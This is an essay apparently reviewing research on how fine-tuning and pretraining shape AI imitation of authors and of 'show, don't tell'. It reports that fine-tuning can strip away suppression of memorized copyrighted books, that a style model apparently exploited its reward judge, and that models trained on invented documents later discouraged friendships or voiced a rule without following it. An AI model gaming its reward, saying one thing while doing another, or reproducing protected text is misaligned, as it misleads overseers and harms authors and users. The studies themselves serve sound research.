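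The imitation may also have been poor because GPT-4o was not pretrained on the finished book. The test passage came from *Rejection*, which was published in September 2024, and the researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, although magazines had already printed some of the stories by then. If fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, we would expect a poor imitation. But this is one excerpt by one author, who also had the smallest fine-tuning set.

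### Losing the chatbot manner

Some of the improvement may have little to do with any particular author. The detector Pangram labelled 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram more strongly identified as AI-written, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it.

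Fine-tuning on almost any good novel might weaken the chatbot style that Anand and colleagues traced to the later stages of training. A copy of GPT-4o trained on Ishiguro could then imitate Atwood better than the ordinary version does, simply because it no longer sounds like a chatbot. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked each copy to imitate only the author it was trained on, so their results can't show how much of the gain was specific to that author.

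### Passages from books outside the fine-tuning data

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) did fine-tune models on one author's books and test them on another's, but they measured copying, not style. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, much the same task as in the style experiment. They tested the models on books absent from the fine-tuning data and measured the share of each book's words that a model reproduced in runs of at least five words, not counting phrases already in the summary.

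The ordinary GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% of a book on average, with no unbroken run longer than 26 words. Models fine-tuned on other books by the same author reproduced 35.2%. Models fine-tuned only on Murakami reproduced 48.5% of books by 32 other authors, with some runs exceeding 460 words. Short matches mean little, because text generated for one book matched 11.1% of an unrelated book by chance, but chance can't explain the long runs. For the fine-tuned GPT-4o, runs of at least 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

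The two tests used different books, and the Murakami test included many bestsellers, so the higher average after training on Murakami doesn't mean that his novels work better than an author's own. Across all the books, the number of Goodreads ratings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how much the models reproduced.

The choice of training author made little difference. Five random pairs of training and test authors gave similar results, and training on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as training on Murakami's when the test book was Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on machine-written stories produced almost no long runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning restores a model's access to text it stored in pretraining, if the fine-tuning text overlaps with the pretraining data. That is plausible, but Woolf's novels also differ from the machine-written stories in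 richness and difficulty, which could also explain the result. Literary fiction written after the models' pretraining would be a cleaner control.

Llama 3.1 405B gives further evidence, because its base version is public. The base model reproduced as much as 92% of a test book. Instruction tuning suppressed the text without erasing it. The instruction-tuned version reproduced 10.5% to 24.5%, and fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised the range to 49.7–80.3%.

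Fine-tuning on Murakami caused these models to reproduce *The Handmaid's Tale* in the counterfactual sense that the ordinary versions mostly didn't. But Woolf's novels had nearly the same effect, and the sentences came from copies of Atwood's book in the pretraining data. An attribution method that ranked only the fine-tuning examples would still rank a Murakami passage first, which would identify what triggered the copying but not the source of the text.

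The same mistake is possible with style. One expert who preferred the fine-tuned imitation of Díaz praised its Spanish words and slang, including "fukú", which doesn't occur in the original passage. Fukú is the name of a curse in Díaz's novel *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*, which could have supplied the word through fine-tuning. But when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on Díaz's other books, it reproduced 73 consecutive words from *Oscar Wao*, so it had almost certainly already seen the novel in pretraining.

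A model may be able to recite a page of Díaz without being able to write a new one in his style. Chakrabarty and colleagues replaced any output that quoted the original passage. In the excerpts they kept, the share of words in phrases that matched the author's books ranged from zero for five authors to 10.2% for Ishiguro. Replacing the outputs that quoted the original made the comparison fairer, but it also removed the clearest signs that a model was reproducing memorized text. Partial memorization of the original could still have helped a model, since readers had that passage in front of them when they judged style.

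### A reward for resembling Austen

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a style without giving the model a correct passage to reproduce. Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, rewarded a model with 8 billion parameters for resembling Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens or Thomas Hardy. They trained a separate version for each author with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several stories for the same prompt, here 16, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. The reward was

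$$r = 0.6\,r_{\text{style}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{content}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{complete}}.$$

A judge network scored style by measuring how similar two texts were. It had been trained on pairs of passages from Project Gutenberg books. The target scores were high for passages from different books by the same author and low for passages by different authors on similar subjects. During GRPO, the judge compared each story with a passage from a single target book, such as *Pride and Prejudice*. If two stories score 0.4 and 0.7 for style and are otherwise equal, the second receives a reward 0.18 higher. Training then makes the second story's wording more probable, without giving the model an example of how Austen would have told that story.

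The model fine-tuned on Austen's books averaged 0.984 for style, while GPT-oss-120B, the best of the larger models without this training, scored 0.521 for Austen. The fine-tuned models for the other authors averaged 0.962 for Twain, compared with 0.663 for GPT-oss-120B, 0.819 for Hardy (compared with 0.511) and 0.807 for Dickens (compared with 0.370).

The judge that supplied the reward also produced these scores, and no human readers checked them. A score of 1 corresponds to the 75th percentile for genuine pairs of passages by one author, so the imitations of Austen, which average 0.984, score higher than most genuine pairs. This suggests that the model learned to exploit features the judge rewards, which may differ from what a reader would call Austen's style. Liu, Bahja and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may still respond partly to shared vocabulary.

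The style also had sources other than the reward. Before GRPO, the researchers used the same judge to filter GPT-oss-120B's imitations of the four target books, then trained the model on the imitations that remained. The GRPO prompts also contained passages from those books, and most pretraining collections include Austen and Dickens. Scoring the model just before and after GRPO would show how much the reward added. Scoring the Austen version for similarity to Dickens would show whether it had become more like Austen or only more like nineteenth-century fiction in general.

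### An author absent from pretraining

To separate teaching from bringing out, researchers need an author whose work the model has never seen. A novelist with several unpublished manuscripts would do, as long as the style isn't a close imitation of a famous one. Another option is a model with public pretraining data, such as OLMo, because researchers can search the data for the author's books. They should also fine-tune versions on somebody else's books and ask them to imitate the same author. In a simple form, the two explanations predict the following results:

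| Author to imitate | Books used for fine-tuning | If fine-tuning teaches the style | If it brings out pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pretraining data | The same author's | Good imitation | Good imitation |
| In pretraining data | Another author's | Poor imitation | Good imitation |
| Absent from pretraining data | The same author's | Good imitation | Poor imitation |
| Absent from pretraining data | Another author's | Poor imitation | Poor imitation |

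Apart from the partial exception of Tulathimutte, Chakrabarty and colleagues tested only the first row, where both explanations predict the same result. The second row could be tested without unpublished novels, by having readers compare Atwood imitations from a model fine-tuned on Atwood with those from a model fine-tuned on Murakami. Neither model should sound much like a chatbot, so a clear preference for the Atwood model's imitations would show that her books contributed something specific.

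Pretraining may well supply common literary habits while fine-tuning adds the unusual ones. The third row would also be the best place to retest the effect of corpus size. Researchers could fine-tune on one manuscript, then three, then six, and have readers judge many excerpts from each version.

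## What attribution can show about a learned craft principle

A model that imitates Atwood well may have learned only what is specific to her. A craft principle is more general, because a writer can apply it to any material. The best-known example is "show, don't tell", the advice to convey an emotion through action and detail without naming it. *Show, Don't Tell* (Hartenberger, 2025) contrasts "The woman was secretly sad" with "The woman hid her tears behind sunglasses".

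Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a woman comes home from her husband's funeral. The model writes that she fills the kettle for two, stops, and pours half the water away. Nobody mentions grief. One such scene is weak evidence that the model has learned the principle of implying emotion, since it could have adapted a passage from its training data. A model that has learned the principle can also imply grief in settings that its training text never connected with grief, such as a repair crew on an orbiting telescope. It also uses plain statement when the scene calls for it, such as when the widow phones the pension office to say that her husband has died.

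Hartenberger, who teaches writing at UCLA, notes that good stories need both showing and telling, so a model that never names an emotion has learned a habit rather than the principle. Deciding which scenes call for showing takes judgement. The Kenyon Review's *In Defense of "Show Don't Tell"* (2018) supports the rule but reports Cecilia Tan's objection that it works only when writer and reader share assumptions about the world. The half-emptied kettle, for example, means little to a reader who has never made tea for somebody else. Any test of the claim therefore needs human readers as well as a count of emotion words.

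### Claims and denials

Hartenberger denies that models can show an emotion without naming it. When she asked ChatGPT to describe a peaceful day at a pond, it began by calling the day serene and tranquil. She gives two reasons. A model predicts common phrases, so it writes "gentle breeze", and a chatbot answers a request as directly as it can, so "by design, it cannot be oblique or indirect". The first reason doesn't rule this out, because the next sentence of a good novel often shows an emotion without naming it, and a model that predicts novels well has to do the same. The second reason depends on how developers train chatbots, which they can change. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on an author's books was enough to make expert readers prefer its imitations to those of trained writers.

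A more careful denial is that models reproduce the outward signs of the principle without following it. *They Took My Job* quotes an AI-written story about loss whose narrator remarks that detail makes endings bearable, but then tells instead of showing, announcing that "Grief, as I've learned, is a delta". In *AI Can't Write Good Fiction*, the blogger justismills complains that the choices in such stories are the most obvious ones at every level, but considers this fixable in principle. *Ok, AI Can Write Pretty Good Fiction Now* argues that newer models have improved a good deal.

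*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and de Oliveira, 2026) makes the most direct claim that models have learned the principle of showing an emotion without naming it. Presa and de Oliveira had two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, write 60 scenes under three instructions: to narrate freely, to avoid clichés, or to show and never name the emotion. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature whose activation rose most under the third instruction, then added that feature's direction to the activations while the model wrote freely. With this change, Gemma's scene of a couple breaking up over dinner opened with the clink of silverware, had a man push away his untouched pasta, and contained no emotion words. Presa and de Oliveira conclude that each model represents the principle as a single direction that can be turned up.

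Their Llama example is less convincing. The steered version has "a melancholy veil" over the restaurant and shadows of the couple's hearts that "weighed heavy", so it still tells the reader the emotions, with more description added. The same Llama feature made the model describe itself as having a body when asked about its inner experience, so it may represent sensory, bodily prose in general. It could also represent compliance with an instruction to show, since the researchers used such an instruction to find it. No human readers judged the scenes. Steering towards more showing also can't test whether the model would stop at the right moment.

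Automated scores have the same gap. In September 2026, GLM 5.3 scored 100% on a check for told emotion in NC Bench (2026), for a fantasy scene about entering an ancient ruin. A model can get full marks on such a check by writing a scene without emotion, or by never naming an emotion anywhere.

### Six explanations

Presa and de Oliveira suggest that writing manuals in the pretraining data may have produced the feature, and that attribution could disprove this. At least five other explanations are possible, and the table shows what attribution should find under each. "Examples" are passages of fiction that show an emotion without naming it.

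| Explanation | Where influence falls | Same sources for unlike scenes? | Without manuals | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied passages | A few passages | No | No change | Showing stops once those passages are gone |
| Imitation of one author | That author's books and imitations of them | Mostly | No change | Weaker if that author's books are gone |
| Genre habit | Very many stories of one kind | Yes, within the genre | Little change | Much weaker |
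| Rule inferred from examples | Many stories of different kinds | Yes | Little change | Much weaker |
| Rule taken from manuals | Manuals rank near the top | Yes | Weaker | Partly survives |
| Habit shaped by reward | Thinly spread over pretraining text, stronger in rated responses | Yes, among rated responses | Little change | Little change unless the model never learns to show at all |

These two explanations matter most here, but they will be hard to separate using attribution alone because the rows for a genre habit and an inferred rule are almost the same.

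A genre habit would look different from one genre to another. *An Analysis of Emotion Communication Channels in Fan Fiction* (2019) found that characters in its sample were mostly alone when they felt sad, and that they felt it "in the body", with few outward signs. A model that had absorbed this habit would convey sadness through bodily sensations, such as a tight chest, more often than through objects, such as a kettle.

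Manuals and examples are also hard to separate historically. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who traces "show, don't tell" to the American writing programmes of the 1940s and 1950s. Graduates of those programmes wrote fiction that followed the advice, so a model could learn the rule from their fiction without training on a manual.

### Procedures in mathematics

The idea of inferring a general rule from a pattern of influence comes from work on arithmetic. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models look up the steps of a solution or apply a method. If a model looks up the steps, different documents should be influential for each question, whereas if it applies a method, the same documents should be influential for every question of that type.

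The researchers used EK-FAC to score how much each of 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, influenced the replies of two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. To compare replies of different lengths, they divided each influence score by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the whole reply.

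The influence scores of the 5 million documents were correlated between reasoning questions of the same type, most strongly for slope questions in the larger model, but not between most pairs of factual questions. The researchers also searched the 500 highest-ranking documents for each question's answer. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Some of the missing answers were elsewhere in the sample but had little influence. Documents that showed a method often ranked high instead. For all 20 slope questions, the top 100 documents for the larger model included code or a formula for calculating a slope.

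The correlations could have come from the shared wording of the questions, so Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. They mostly found no correlation. They acknowledge that the formatting of the steps accounts for some of the original effect.

In the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated for reasoning than for facts, although a general method would be expected to draw on many documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it, or that the result may be noise. Another explanation for the study's overall findings is that the documents that really matter for reasoning are so rare that the sample missed them. They think this unlikely because the documents they did find were so relevant. They also left out the fine-tuning data, although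 fine-tuned models wrote the answers.

The same method would need an extra control for grief. Suppose the influence of document $d$ on scene $q$ is the sum of three unrelated parts:

$$s_{dq} = g_d + m_d + r_{dq}.$$

Here $g_d$ reflects how much the document is about grief, $m_d$ how much it shows emotion without naming it, and $r_{dq}$ everything specific to that scene. The correlation between the scores for two scenes in unlike settings is then

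$$\frac{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_m^2+\sigma_r^2},$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one part across documents. If the variances are 3 for grief, 0 for manner and 1 for the rest, the correlation is 0.75, although showing contributes nothing. The remedy is the subtraction that Sindlinger and colleagues used for grammar, here with a second version of each scene that names the grief. Any correlation that remains between scenes is better evidence of a shared manner.

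### Text that drives a general ability

Unlike Ruis and colleagues, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained models without the influential documents in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They also traced an internal component instead of a reply, mainly the induction head, a part of the model that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Zorald Pfaff" and later "Zorald", an induction head makes "Pfaff" more probable, whatever the names mean. These heads help models learn from examples in a prompt.

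The method restricts the influence function to the component's own parameters, $\theta_u$, and replaces the behaviour with a measure $f$ of how well the component does its job:

$$\mathcal{I}_u(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_u} f^\top\, H_u^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_u}\mathcal{L}(z).$$

In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, the texts that ranked highest for induction heads were full of repetition, including LaTeX, XML, database rows and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". The same texts ranked high for different heads. Removing top-ranked texts, at most 10% of the data, delayed or held back the formation of the heads, while removing random texts had almost no effect. Repeating the top texts made the heads form sooner.

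XML files are an unexpected source for an ability to learn from examples. A model might likewise learn to leave an emotion unnamed from police reports or stage directions, which describe actions without comment. A search limited to literary fiction and writing manuals would miss them.

When the researchers removed the top texts, the heads still eventually reached about the same strength. They also kept developing when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the training samples for a time. The top texts sped up learning that most text contributes to a little. So if a researcher removed every writing manual and the finished model was unchanged, the manuals might still have played a part, and the researcher would need to check how early the ability appeared.

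*Rewriting History* (2025) ran into a similar problem with factual knowledge. After the study removed the documents that search methods had identified as relevant, models learned the facts less well but still scored far above the baseline.

Chen and colleagues also applied their method to sparse autoencoder features, though only in preliminary examples without retraining. With $f$ as the activation of the "show, don't tell" feature, the method could test Presa and de Oliveira's idea about manuals. Outsiders can't run this test on Llama or Gemma because those models' pretraining data are not public. They would first have to find such a feature in a model like OLMo.

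A small amount of text can also teach something general. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) continued the pretraining of two copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, one on ordinary documents and the other on a mix with 3% synthetic documents. On a test of whether the model composes a new answer or copies one from its prompt, the copy trained with synthetic documents was right 99.4% of the time and the other 1.3%. The change had happened by 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them synthetic. The comparison does not show which property of the synthetic documents mattered. In a related result, *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn more from ordinary text and code if they first train briefly on abstract, structured data.

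### Descriptions and demonstrations

The manual explanation requires a model to turn a description of a behaviour into the behaviour. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025, with Ruis as a co-author) tested this with invented computer programs. Models trained only on a program's code learned almost nothing about running it. But they could learn a new program from its code if they had first trained on other programs together with worked examples. After this training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right result 37% of the time for programs it had never seen run. Training on the code of one program could be as effective as training on up to 100 worked examples.

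The rule helped most when the examples were skewed. Cook and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ciphers that replace each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A model trained on worked examples that favoured certain numbers did worse on the others, and adding the cipher's code largely corrected this. A manual on conveying emotion might similarly help a model trained mostly on passages about grieving widows to convey emotion in other situations. However, the models learned better from code than from the same instructions in plain English, so a writing manual might help less.

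Results on rules of conduct are less encouraging. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about an invented charter for dispatching ships, then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated five of its seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. A Gemma model improved only from 26% to 37%. Some of the charter documents demonstrated the two rules, and replacing these demonstrations with the same amount of description made the gains smaller.

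Baines and colleagues also found that a model can describe a rule well without following it. In a related experiment, the examples fitted both the charter and the pursuit of profit. Changing 2% of them to favour profit cut the rate at which GLM followed the charter from 90% to 13%, but the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. Similarly, a model that explains "show, don't tell" perfectly may not follow it when writing.

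Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a Claude model on examples of an assistant resisting temptations to misbehave lowered its rate of misbehaviour in similar tests from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The explained responses were still demonstrations, so this result is not evidence that a rule alone is enough. Kutasov and colleagues think that principles and demonstrations work best together. Many writing manuals combine them by giving a rule, a weak sentence and an improved one.

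Descriptions can also have a delayed effect. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about an invented character, Ducky, that explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The models showed neither behaviour after this training. When they were then fine-tuned on the duck style alone, they also began to discourage friendships. Across three such characters and two models, the behaviour left out of fine-tuning appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, and never in models that had not been trained on the documents. In a further test, some documents paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. Fine-tuning on the duck style then produced whisky recommendations in 64% of responses, although no document had connected the duck style with whisky.

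Suppose a model is trained on a manual that says writers of spare prose leave feelings unspoken, and later fine-tuning on spare prose makes the model stop naming emotions. A ranking of the fine-tuning data would include the spare prose but not the manual, which the model saw earlier. As in subliminal learning, the examples that trigger a behaviour need not contain it.

### What the pattern of influence leaves open

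We would expect the influence behind a craft principle to be spread across many training documents, but the same is true of any common habit. The em dash, for example, appears in countless documents, but a model's overuse of it is not a principle of craft. Concentrated influence doesn't count against a principle either, since a few documents can teach a rule that applies everywhere, just as a student may learn to show emotion from one good chapter.

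Finding the same sources behind unlike scenes is better evidence, provided that the researchers have controlled for topic. But two models that have learned different things could both produce this result. Suppose both were trained on the same thousand stories of bereavement, in many of which somebody lays a place or makes tea for the dead. One model has learned that grieving people handle cups and plates, while the other has learned that they act for a moment as if the dead were still alive. Attribution might rank the same thousand stories highest for both models, and both would write the kettle scene. In the scene on the orbiting telescope, where there is no kettle, the first model has learned nothing it can use. The second can have an engineer save the last ration of coffee for a colleague who died that morning.

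Attribution can identify the training data that influenced a model's writing, but not whether the model learned a general rule from it. Researchers can look for such a rule inside the model. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) found one direction in a coding model's activations for what a program does and another for the language Haskell, and applying both made the model write that program in Haskell. In a small synthetic setting, training on sources that shared a mechanism was enough to produce reusable parts like these. If a writing model had separate directions for grief and for leaving it unnamed, and they combined in unfamiliar scenes, that would be good evidence that the model had learned something like a rule, though it wouldn't show whether the rule came from Chekhov or a manual.

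### An experiment

A convincing test would change the training data and check the model's behaviour where the explanations predict different results. Researchers could pretrain four versions of an open model: one on the full data, one without the rules in writing manuals, one without examples of emotion shown but not named, and one without either. They would need the fourth because one source may make up for the loss of the other, like the wedding speeches and greeting-card verses in the earlier example. Sample passages in manuals would count as examples. Researchers would replace the examples with ordinary scenes from the same books to keep those authors and genres in the data. As a control, they would remove the same amount of random text from a fifth version.

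All the versions would then receive the same fine-tuning, since the effect of a description may stay hidden until then. Professional writers would prepare prompts for familiar scenes, for scenes in settings absent from the training data, and for scenes in which somebody ought to state the emotion plainly. Readers who don't know which model wrote a text would say what the character feels. A scene would count as a success at showing only if it doesn't name the emotion and most readers identify it. A useful summary is

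$$D = p_{\text{suitable}} - p_{\text{plain}},$$

the rate of showing where it suits the scene minus the rate where the writers wanted plain statement. A model that shows in 90% of suitable scenes and 85% of the others scores only 5 points. One with rates of 75% and 15% scores 60, which is much better evidence of a principle even though it shows less often.

| Explanation | Change that weakens showing most | Unfamiliar settings | Scenes that need plain statement |
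|---|---|---|---|
| Copied passages | Removing those passages | Mostly fails | Depends on the passage |
| Imitation of one author | Removing that author and imitators | Works, with the author's mannerisms | Follows the author's practice |
| Genre habit | Removing examples from that genre | Works if the scene resembles the genre | Keeps showing |
| Rule inferred from examples | Removing examples from all genres | Works | States the emotion, if the training stories did so in such scenes |
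| Rule taken from manuals | Removing manuals | Works | States the emotion, if the manuals explain when to |
| Habit shaped by reward | Changing the reward | Works | Keeps showing, unless the reward discouraged it |

Two rows of the table need further training runs. To test whether the principle came from one author, researchers would remove only that author's books and known imitations from the training data. To test whether it came from reward, they would repeat preference training without the pairs in which the preferred response shows an emotion and the rejected one names it.

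This test is expensive because it requires a model large enough to write coherent fiction. Removal will also be incomplete for a rule this widespread. Researchers could avoid both problems by inventing a rule, much as Baines and colleagues used an invented charter. The rule could belong to a fictional literary tradition in which narrators convey shame by describing the light in a room, except in letters, where characters confess it outright. Researchers could take a model that already writes well and train it further on stories that follow the rule, a manual that explains it, or both. If none of the stories contained a letter, and the model's characters confessed shame in letters only when the training included the manual, the model would have learned the exception from the manual's description.
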